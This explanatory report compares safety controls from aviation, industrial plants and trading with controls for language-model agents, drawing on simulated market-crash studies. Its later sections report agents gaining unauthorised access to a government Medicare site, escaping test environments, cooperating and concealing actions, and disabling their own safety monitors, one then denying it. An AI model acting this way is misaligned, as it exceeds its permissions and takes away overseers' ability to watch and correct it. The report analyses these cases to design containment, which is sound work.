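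The FAA has also objected that the draft international standard for machine learning pays too much attention to how developers build a model and too little to the finished model. The agency wants measurements of the installed system, such as its expected error and how far its output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection is fair, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But under Butler and Finelli's limit, measurements alone cannot show that a system meets a very low permitted failure rate. Approving a more critical system will probably require evidence about both the process and the finished model, and perhaps a conventional backup.

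Manufacturers would like to avoid proving the same system separately to the FAA and EASA. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that leaders of the two agencies would meet regularly to review approval routes for new technology, including cockpit automation.

### Three drafts and no final rules

EASA and the standards bodies had three main documents in progress in early December 2026, and had finished none of them.

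Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is the closest to becoming a rule. EASA published it in November 2025 to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation, and it covers assurance, human factors and ethics for AI at levels 1 and 2. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had ended in March and EASA had yet to publish its responses. The proposal is general, and a second one is supposed to apply it to particular parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said the second would follow in 2026.

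The Concept Paper is guidance, and EASA can already use it in individual projects by attaching special conditions to an approval. The second issue, from March 2024, covered levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the simulated pricing programs used. The comment period closed on 12 August, but in early December EASA still listed the issue as a proposal.

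According to mefby's essay, the proposal allows a separate "operational oversight system" at level 3 to replace the person who would otherwise watch the AI. This resembles a chemical plant's separate shutdown system and has the same weakness, because it helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the AI. A simple check on a measured limit might meet that condition, but a second network trained on similar pictures probably would not.

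The proposal also introduces a "net safety benefit". If a developer can show that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA may lower the required assurance level by one step, though never for the worst failures. Regulators used similar reasoning for Garmin's Emergency Autoland, but the benefit was much smaller on the Colorado flight, when both pilots were conscious. EASA told the Asian and Pacific regulators that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It will have to decide who checks that a system still provides the promised benefit.

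The third document is the standard that the FAA criticised, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software, and European and American regulators could then accept the same evidence. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. That month SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By October 2026 the working group's target had moved to 31 December, and a companion study of reinforcement learning was due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only software levels C and D, because the group could not agree on guidance for A and B.

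### What EASA says about language models

EASA's 2024 guidance left large language models for later. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 covers them and would let developers use ready-made ones, with strict limits on the harm a failure could do and careful performance tests. A developer who buys a ready-made model may know little about its training data, so much of the usual evidence would be missing, and limiting the possible harm is the obvious way to compensate.

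The same proposal covers only AI built for specific jobs in defined conditions. It puts artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do almost any job, outside "what can presently be certified". A language model can do many different jobs, so a developer would have to give it a specific job and state the conditions. Lufthansa's project, which EASA included in a 2025 conference on AI, takes this approach with an assistant that helps with troubleshooting.

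Under EASA's approach, an AI tool that an aviation company uses in its own work may need no approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related task without checking it, EASA wants the tool qualified to a standard that matches the risk. A language model that drafts maintenance reports could therefore avoid formal approval, as long as an engineer really does verify each draft. Bainbridge's work gives reason to doubt that engineers will keep doing so once the drafts are nearly always right.

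## Language-model trading agents and existing market controls, 2025 and 2026

Brokers already let language models trade shares, while aviation regulators are still working out how to certify them. The models' orders go through much the same checks as orders from any other program, and regulators wrote those checks for programs that followed fixed rules. Trading is therefore the most direct test so far of whether controls built for narrow algorithms also work on general-purpose models.

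The execution algorithm that set off the 2010 crash followed one simple rule, to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. A language-model agent might instead be told "don't let me depend too much on technology shares" and decide for itself what to trade. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that models in a simulated market kept consistently to the strategies they were given. But Lopez-Lira also points out that such traders have no clear rules or objective function, so a tester can't predict what the agent will do next by reading its rules.

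These agents are also slow. TradingAgents, a popular research design, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision, whereas a high-frequency program trades many times a second. And the same model can give different answers to the same question. But although the agent's reasoning is open-ended, it sends an ordinary order for a stated number of shares, so a control that inspects only orders has a reasonable chance of working.

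### Robinhood's agent accounts

In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents of their choice, at first only to trade shares. By the end of September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). That is about 200 uses per account a day, most of them presumably to look something up. Robinhood then announced agents inside its own app, for customers who don't want to set one up themselves. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

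The sums are still small. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's October earnings call, puts the assets in agent accounts at more than $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform. This is about 0.06% of the total, or roughly $1,700 per account. Professional firms are cautious too. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that they mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. (Sarah Breeden is the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability.)

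Robinhood's main control is to restrict the agent to the money in a separate account. Customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off, and they can disconnect the agent with one tap. But Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, warns that AI strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

Robinhood's launch terms (2026) state that the company does not control, supervise, monitor or audit customers' agents, and that customers bear all the risk of the agents' orders. The American market access rule still requires whichever broker sends those orders to an exchange to check them, but nobody other than the customer has to check the strategy behind them. European rules would require a trading firm to test a new algorithm before using it, while a Robinhood customer can describe a strategy in a chat and have an agent trade on it.

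### Four hundred agents and one false headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs have public code, but none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that can't send orders to a real market, so their designers had little need for limits. Someone who connected one to a brokerage account would have to add them.

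To find out what harm the missing limits could cause, Wang and Saxena tested OpenAI's Luna, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini. Each model held 300 shares and was given the last five minutes of prices. In half the cases, it was also given an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

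The models behaved differently when they were given only prices. Luna never traded. Gemini often bought after a fall, and DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its holding was already losing money.

The researchers then put hundreds of agents that decided in these ways into a simulated market for a single share worth $100. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price was too low, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar below $100. Suppose a fund sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price falls until the buyers can keep up:

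733 ÷ 80 ≈ $9.20 below the share's value

That is a fall of 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the average fall was 17.3%, because agents that were losing money sold as well. With Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and Luna agents made no difference. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%.

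The false headline led the agents to sell without a fund selling first. Together the 400 agents held 120,000 shares. A fund selling that many over ten minutes would lower the price by only 2.6%, but the agents sold within about four minutes, each in a single order, and the price fell 9.6%. Each order was for 300 shares at an ordinary price, so it would have passed a broker's price and size limits, and it needed no credit because the agent already owned the shares.

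Wang and Saxena tried several controls. These are the average deepest falls with DeepSeek agents:

| Market | After the false headline | In the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, loss and position limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, freeze and limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

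The exchange pause in the third row uses the American price band, 5% either side of the five-minute average. It didn't begin in any of 300 runs with the false headline because the agents were too slow to trigger it. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average falls too, to $96.80. The bottom of the band is then $91.96, so the price is still just inside it. If the price fell as far within a few seconds, it would hit the band at about $95, and trading would pause.

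The automatic freeze compares the price with its level a minute earlier and reacts to a much smaller fall. It then blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes, without input from the model. The limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Either control alone kept the agents from deepening the 2010-sized crash. With only the limits, 6% of the false-headline runs still ended in a crash, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money.

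When the researchers set the loss limit to sell an agent's holding instead of just stopping the agent, 400 of 450 shocks caused the price to fall by more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits, much as portfolio insurance is thought to have done in 1987.

The freeze also halts agents unnecessarily on quiet days. In an average calm hour, it halted the Gemini agents 2.4 times, which could keep them out of the market for 24 minutes, but halted the DeepSeek agents only 0.6 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms and worked nearly as well.

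### How far to trust the simulation

The number of agents needed for a crash is the least reliable result, because the simulated share is thinly traded and crashing a deeper market would take more agents. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep, and note that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one share, many times the average amount in a Robinhood agent account. Together, the 1,500 agents would need to hold $45 million of the same share, or about 18% of all the money in those accounts.

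The simulated agents also resemble each other more than real ones would. When each agent decided at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the false headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. When the agents had five different investing styles, crashes became rare with 200 agents but still happened in every run with 400. Variety therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash but doesn't make one impossible. None of the agents had to wait for a customer's approval. Robinhood requires that approval by default, and it would probably spread the sales out further.

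The evidence for the controls is stronger. In all 15 versions of the simulated market, the freeze and the limits kept each fall within about one percentage point of its size without agents. Both controls use prices and positions, so they don't depend on why the model wants to sell. However, the simulation favours them by assuming that bargain hunters never stop buying, whereas many firms withdrew in 2010. If agents one day did much of the buying, freezing them all at once could remove the liquidity the market needed to recover.

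### Order checks on ordinary tasks

An agent can also cause problems in ordinary market conditions. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate jobs in a simulated market. In some sessions the model had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply, and in others it acted as a market maker with a cap on its holdings. The researchers ran 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each and looked for patterns that a surveillance team might question.

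Every alert came from an agent trading with itself while making a market. An agent that is offering to sell at $10.01 may send an order to buy at $10.02 and so buy its own shares. Such trades make a share look more heavily traded than it is, and traders have used them deliberately to mislead others. The study did not assess intent, and an agent that failed to track its own orders would produce the same pattern. Without order checks, Sonnet traded with itself in 12 of 60 market-making sessions, and Haiku in 3 of 240.

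Checks on each order necessarily reduced the number of alerts to zero, because they reject any order that would trade against the same account. An old and simple control can therefore stop a language-model agent from making this mistake, but the absence of alerts is not evidence that the agent has become more careful.

The checks also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, meaning shares it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, only 16 would have been trades with itself, while 63 broke a limit on how many different prices an account could quote at once. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from that limit, which had nothing to do with the alerts and which a broker could probably loosen.

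Nandi and colleagues also added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct to the model's instructions. In sessions without order checks, Sonnet then traded with itself in 2 of 30, down from 10 of 30. Haiku, which rarely traded with itself anyway, completed less trading and gained no detectable benefit. A reminder is easy to write, but it's a poor substitute for a check that rejects the order.

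In 118 sessions, about 7% of the total, the model sent at least one reply that the software couldn't read as an order. The simulator treated these replies as decisions to do nothing. That is a sensible default for a buyer, but a market maker that does nothing may leave old offers in the market while the price moves away from them.

### Would AI traders copy each other?

Some evidence also suggests that language models could make markets steadier. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models as the traders in classic experiments where each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their own hint, while people sometimes ignore theirs and follow the crowd, so widespread AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*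 (2025) similarly found that models paid more attention than people did to what an asset was worth, and that their markets did not reproduce large bubbles.

The models in the first study did follow the crowd when the researchers steered them towards maximising profit and following was profitable. The study's design may also have made its simulated traders look steadier than real ones. According to slides by Lee (2026), each trader's answer was the average of four models' answers, and those models are now well out of date.

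These results are consistent with the crash simulation, where the agents didn't copy each other but read the same headline and separately reached the same conclusion. Ignoring the crowd is little help if most of the crowd uses the same model. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Autopilot channels and safety valves have the same common-cause problem. Robinhood may unintentionally add to it by offering one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026. AI traders could quite possibly make slow bubbles rarer and sudden falls more common.

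Central banks are still studying the question. In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Its Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank launched *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), which will compare language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The partners appear to have published no results by early December.

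### Approval by people and market-wide stops

Breeden told a central banking conference on 30 June 2026 that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought that relying on a person for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. Robinhood's default, which requires the customer to approve each trade, works for someone who trades twice a week. But the company also plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent follow a standing instruction around the clock. Customers who use it will have to either turn approval off or leave overnight trades waiting until they wake, when prices may have changed.

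In her view, regulators now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The Bank of England is exploring whether markets need a tool like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents on brokerage platforms, including whether the agents' trading decisions were correlated.

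A market-wide stop would need a trigger, and the simulations suggest that choosing one is hard. A trigger like the existing price band may miss a fall that takes several minutes, while one sensitive enough to catch it may go off needlessly several times a day. Regulators would also have to decide whom to stop. Halting everyone would hold back the buyers who might end the crash, although the five-second pause in 2010 seems to have brought buyers back. Halting only the agents would require knowing which orders are theirs. Robinhood could identify them from its separate agent accounts, but an exchange couldn't unless brokers marked the orders. A customer who ran an agent through an ordinary account elsewhere would escape the stop.

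An opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives in July 2026 supported circuit breakers and called for prudent limits on borrowing. Borrowing limits would restrict how large a position an agent could build, without anyone having to identify its orders or predict its behaviour. They would not have prevented the selling after the false headline, because the simulated agents were selling shares their customers already owned.

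## Whether these controls carry over to open-ended AI agents

A broker receives an ordinary order no matter how a trading agent reached its decision. Most AI agents' actions have no such standard form. An office agent might send a message, move a file and cancel a subscription within a minute, and no price or quantity measures how wrong any of these actions was.

By 2017 researchers were using trading agents as a case study for regulating autonomous agents in general. They expected such agents to make more kinds of decisions on their own initiative, which would require clearer legal and ethical limits and better enforcement. Trading is a good place to study how large numbers of agents affect one another. But limits on agents probably look more effective in trading than they would be elsewhere, because a broker or an exchange can inspect every order in the same format.

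### Showing correct behaviour or limiting the damage

The earlier controls follow two strategies. In aviation and on railways, engineers mostly try to show that a machine will behave correctly before it carries passengers. For example, they write down what an autopilot should do at 50 feet, trace that requirement to the code and test it. In chemical plants and on stock markets, they put more effort into limiting the damage, whatever the machine does. A tank's shutdown valve and a broker's credit check both enforce a limit even if nobody knows what went wrong.

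The strategies overlap, since train protection also limits what a careless driver can do, and somebody still has to show that the shutdown valve will close. But when the strategy is to limit the damage, the device that has to be shown to work is smaller and simpler.

An open-ended agent is a poor candidate for proof of correct behaviour. No document specifies what it should do with a request like "arrange my trip", and even for ordinary flight software, testing can't establish the very low failure rates that regulators want. A model may also recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that one model considered it might be under test in 96% of cases. Suspecting a test isn't the same as behaving differently because of it, but testers can no longer take for granted that what they measure will continue in service. (Narrow software has done this too. Volkswagen's diesel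 cars cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test, but only because people had programmed them to.)

Limiting the damage therefore looks like the better strategy for agents. But it also depends on certain conditions, which were mostly already met at the plants and brokers that used it.

### Seven conditions

The earlier controls relied on seven conditions, though few of the systems met them all:

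| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not | An open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specified task | Altitude hold | Pricing programs that learned their own strategies | No |
| A bounded environment | A fenced metro line | A stock market | Only if someone encloses it, and the enclosure holds |
| A quick safe state | A storage tank | An aircraft in flight | Partly, because stopping it doesn't undo what it has done |
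| One checkpoint for every action | Orders passing through a broker | Knight Capital's router | Only if every tool goes through it |
| Independent, measurable failures | Valves that wear out | Several versions of one program | Mostly no |
| A fixed version | Certified flight software | Knight's eight servers | Rarely |
| No action on its own controls | An autopilot | None, though intruders reprogrammed a Saudi plant's safety controllers | Not if it can edit the software that monitors it |

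Safety controls in aviation and rail depended most on a specified task and a fixed version of the software, because a proof about one version may not hold for the next. Controls in industrial plants and markets could work without a full specification, but a limit is useless if the machine can bypass it or switch it off.

### Ordinary tasks without a fence

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics while researching public spending on medicines in a test run (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had reached patients' personal details.

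The breach is relevant to two conditions, the specified task and the bounded environment. The assignment was dull and legitimate, and a human researcher would have understood that it didn't include getting into systems without permission. A metro train can't leave its line, whatever its instructions omit, but where an agent with web access can go depends on its own judgement and on how well other people have secured their websites.

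The public learned of the breach only in September. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new laws, starting in 2027, might require companies to report such incidents. By November the government was planning a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Penalties would give developers a reason to build better boundaries, but would not themselves limit what an agent can do.

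An enclosed environment may not hold either. In August OpenAI published a report on internal tests in which agents broke into the company's systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes agents that left restricted testing environments, worked with other agents and in some cases tried to conceal what they had done. These cases come from one company's disclosures, which don't include a count of runs without incidents, so they can't show how often agents get out. They do show that a developer needs to check that a test environment is secure before treating it as the equivalent of a fenced track.

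Some automated systems have worked without a closed environment. Rio Tinto's ore trains cross public roads, but motorists give way, so the trains only have to keep going. An open environment makes an AI agent's task much harder, because almost anything the agent reads on the web could affect what it does next.

### Stopping an agent and checking what it does

An agent is in one respect easier to stop than an aircraft, because someone can end the program at any moment without causing a physical crash. But stopping it doesn't reverse what it has already done. *AI Agent Security*, a blog essay, compares the problem to Knight Capital's losses and warns that a catastrophic automated decision has "no undo button". This is true of completed trades and sent messages, but designers can make much office work reversible. A system can hold outgoing email for 15 minutes and keep deleted files in a separate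 archive for a month. Such delays create a safe state where there was none. They don't help with work that is dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a customer database from one system to another.

Brokers' controls depend on seeing every order. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures industry association, applies the size limit to changed orders as well as new ones, because otherwise a trader could enlarge a small order after it passed the check. The same principle can work for an agent if all its tools go through one gateway, a separate program that approves or rejects each request. If the agent can run code, the gateway must also control the computer's network connection, because the programs the agent writes may be able to contact other services directly. Knight had limits, but its router could send orders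 that were not subject to them. An agent could bypass its gateway in the same way through a single overlooked connection.

### Counting failures

Plant and aviation engineers calculate failure rates for parts that wear out, but rely on rigorous design and checking to deal with software mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that neither approach is enough for AI, because the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it learns.

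Shared mistakes also weaken the popular safeguard of having one model check another. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 1,000, and a second copy of the same model reviews its work and misses one mistake in ten. If the two err independently, a harmful mistake gets through in one task out of 10,000. But if half the mistakes come from a misreading that both copies share, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so a mistake gets through in about one task out of 1,800. The incidents in which OpenAI's agents worked together are a more troubling exception to independence, because a reviewer that cooperates with the agent provides no safeguard.

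Long tasks also make the measurement harder. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that a minor error early in a task can lead to a high-impact action later. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected itself would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so developers can't simply multiply the success rates of individual steps and have to measure whole tasks instead.

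Coding is a partial exception. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, explains that agents do well at software partly because another program can check the result and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to judge it, and there may be no correct answer to compare a long-range plan with. A coding agent's failures are therefore easier to measure than most agents', at least when its tests cover them.

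### Versions that change and agents that edit their monitors

Existing trading rules assume that an algorithm will behave tomorrow as it did when the firm tested it. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund whose trading signal retrains every month and depends on another company's language model. If that company upgrades its model, the strategy can change without any component being broken and without setting off an alert. They found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings reported a formal policy for governing it. (They also report that 88% of finance professionals had no working framework for agents, but that figure comes from a self-selected poll on LinkedIn.)

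Keeping track of versions was difficult even before language models. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma settled charges with the SEC for $90 million after a researcher altered live trading models without adequate oversight, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. An agent can also change when its model stays the same, because its owner adds a tool or edits its instructions, or because it keeps notes from earlier tasks. A company could freeze all of these between tests, much as the FAA for now considers only AI whose training has stopped, but it would then miss improvements that its competitors were getting every few weeks.

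Bank regulators have not yet said whether their controls for financial models should apply to open-ended AI agents. The blog post *Agent Risk Management* reports that American regulators replaced their guidance on financial models in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered it too new and fast-moving.

In the older cases, it hardly needed stating that a machine shouldn't interfere with its own controls. The autopilot at Nagoya worked against the pilots' inputs, but it couldn't rewire the switch that disconnected it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents powered by its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that one of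 the agents, which had been instructed not to send messages on the company's chat app, switched off security alerts. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with its monitoring off.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. It didn't know whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The alerts are off either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If an agent removes a monitor by accident, taking away its permission to change that setting is enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it might look for another way, and the designer would have to plan for that as they would for an intruder.

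The monitor should be somewhere the agent can't alter it. The safety controllers at the Saudi plant had a physical key switch for this purpose, but it failed because someone had left it in the wrong position. This separation is harder to achieve with coding agents, because their job is to change software and monitors are software. A company can keep the monitor on a separate system with separate passwords, but it may be tempted to let the agent maintain that system too, which would give the agent a way to alter the monitor.

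### The case for narrowing each deployment

A company can give a general-purpose model a narrow job. For example, it could give the model access only to unpaid invoices and allow it only to match each one to an order. Qi and colleagues list the usual ways to impose such limits, which include granting an agent the fewest permissions it needs, restricting what its passwords can open and running its programs in a closed environment. If the limits are in ordinary code outside the model, engineers can test them like any other pre-trade control, and they don't depend on the model's judgement. In simulated markets, limits of this kind reduced the damage whichever model was trading.

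This amounts to creating the missing conditions separately for each deployment. The available tools define the boundary, the gateway provides the checkpoint, and separate passwords prevent the agent from accessing its own controls. The company then has to prove only that the gateway enforces its limits, rather than anything about the model's reasoning. That is a much smaller job and closer to what safety engineers have done for decades.

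Reid and colleagues show how far one company can take this. They sort deployments by how much common governance the interacting agents share:

| Tier | Who governs | Nearest older case |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls every agent | A chemical plant or a metro |
| Federated | Several organisations accept a common set of rules | A stock exchange |
| Open | No central authority | None |

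The framework itself doesn't make the comparison in the last column. Within a single organisation, somebody can limit all the agents and stop them all. When several organisations share a platform, none of them can do this alone, and the platform has to take on some of the exchange's role. The five-second pause in May 2010 worked because one exchange could halt trading in the E-mini for everybody. Nobody can halt all the agents on the open internet. One of the two settings that Reid and colleagues consider for agents there is to lock down the agent's operating scope, which is the same narrowing strategy.

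An agent narrowed until it can only match invoices is no longer open-ended, and with a few more restrictions the company might as well have written what Anthropic calls a workflow, with the steps fixed in advance. Narrow limits also tend to loosen, because owners add permissions one by one, each for a good reason. The case that these controls carry over is therefore strongest where a company wants one well-defined job done, and weaker where the agent's appeal is that nobody has to define the job.

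### Khlaaf on the missing operational domain

Khlaaf objects that general models have no defined operating envelope, which makes assessing their risk "intractable" because they have too many possible applications. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. No authority certifies a "generic" vehicle for use in the air, at sea and on the road, and claiming that a general model is safe would be like certifying such a vehicle.

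Supporters of narrowing can accept all of this, and much of their answer comes from Khlaaf, who proposes defining an operational design domain for each use of an AI system. The domain would cover the application, the people involved, the ways the system connects to the world and the assets it could damage. A company would assess the risks of each application separately. On this view, the older methods can carry over to an AI system doing a particular job, but not to the model in general.

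But a list of permissions is an incomplete operational domain. It describes what an agent may do but not the conditions the agent will meet, which a car's domain does describe. An agent that can only read email and draft replies has a short list of actions, yet anyone can write to it about anything. Qi and colleagues cite research in which text from a web page or document acted as an instruction to the agent that read it.

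The company could also restrict what comes in, for example by accepting only invoices from known suppliers in a fixed format. That would largely answer the objection, but it would again make the agent less useful.

Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from alignment, the aim of making AI systems act on human goals and values. A system can do what its designers intended and still hurt people, as happened with the 737 MAX, whose software met its requirements. Even a perfectly obedient agent would therefore need separate limits, which is a reason to place controls outside the model.

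Assessing only the deployment can also be a mistake. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) observes that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its setting, while work on the most capable AI models usually examines the model itself, including whether it could evade human control. A narrow deployment depends on that second kind of work. If a model can get past its limits, which engineers did not have to worry about with the older machines, a careful assessment of the job inside those limits is not worth much.

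### Kolt on delegation

Kolt analyzes AI agents using the law and economics of delegation, which have long dealt with people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. The usual ways to control such people are to give them incentives to do well, monitor them and punish them for abusing their position. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents, whose decisions may be impossible to interpret and too fast and numerous to follow.

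One of Kolt's examples, borrowed from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any website, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may hand part of the work to other agents. The user may not have thought about these questions.

Trading controls are one answer to the first part of this argument. A credit limit works at the program's own speed, without relying on incentives or interpretation. In Kolt's example, a gateway could cap spending at $100,000, restrict the agent to one website and prevent it from hiring other agents, all without reading its reasoning.

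These limits cap most of what the user can lose, but not the harm the agent may do to others. With $100,000 and one website, it could still sell shoddy goods, write misleading descriptions or crowd out honest competitors with copies of their products. The budget doesn't limit those losses, because other people bear them. Financial markets have the same gap. Firms try to fill it with surveillance, but their surveillance staff at least know which patterns to look for after decades of cases. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activities visible and determine who is liable for them.

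The two sides seem to disagree more about which harms matter than about the controls. If the main danger is a runaway program that spends or deletes too much, the older limits should work fairly well on an agent. They protect much less against poor judgement, which is harder to measure and may be more common.

### An agent with email, payments and code

The owner of a hypothetical online bicycle parts shop gives an agent access to the shop's email, a payment account and its website code, and asks it to keep the business running smoothly. A gateway checks every action the agent takes.

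| Permission | Limits the gateway can enforce | Harm that passes them |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Known customers and suppliers only; 50 messages a day | Telling a customer that a brake fits when it doesn't |
| Payments | Approved suppliers only; $200 a payment and $500 a day | Ordering the wrong parts every week |
| Code | No more than 20 deletions a day; no access to backups; owner's approval before publishing | A change that passes its tests but hides older products from the search page |

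The payment limits cap what the agent can spend between the owner's checks. If the agent went completely wrong and the owner looked at the account once a week, the agent could spend at most 7 × $500 = $3,500. This holds whether the cause is a bug, a misunderstanding or a fraudulent invoice from an approved supplier, and the owner can reduce the figure by looking more often. The cap works only if the gateway, like a broker, counts each payment when it leaves and the agent has no other way to pay.

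The deletion limit works the same way. Twenty lost files a day is a nuisance, and the owner can restore them as long as the agent can't reach the backups. The restriction on recipients would stop the agent from sending the customer list to a stranger.

Unlike the other harms, those in the last column don't involve anything unusual in size. The message about the brake goes to a real customer, at an ordinary hour, in good English. To reject it, the gateway would have to check whether the brake fits. Another model could read each message first and would probably catch some mistakes, but the owner would have to rely on that model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. The owner's approval of code changes is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. A Citigroup trader dismissed a long list of warnings with one click, and the owner of a busy shop could easily do the same with the tenth website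 change of the day.

Permissions can also combine in ways that the separate limits don't cover. Suppose a supplier offers a year's stock for $8,000 and the agent accepts by email. The agent has written to an allowed recipient, used one of its 50 messages and spent nothing, but it may have committed the shop to 16 times the daily payment limit. The agent could also ask the shop's bookkeeper, another approved recipient, to pay an invoice from a different account. That payment would bypass the gateway, although an alert bookkeeper would be a better check than anything in the table.

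Information can also become more sensitive when combined. In CIO's *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026), a security tester describes an exercise with a company's internal support agent, which could read tickets, policy documents and the staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Starting from a routine request, the agent produced within two hours an account of a reorganisation that nobody involved had clearance to discuss. Every step complied with the company's policy. A limit on total value would have caught Citigroup's mistaken basket, but the combined sensitivity of several documents isn't a sum that a gateway could check against a limit.

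The shop's owner can still prevent some of these harms by narrowing the agent's job. If the agent can only fill in templates, such as a dispatch notice with the tracking number copied from the database, it can't give bad advice about brakes. But then the customer who asked whether the brake fits has to wait until the owner has time to answer.
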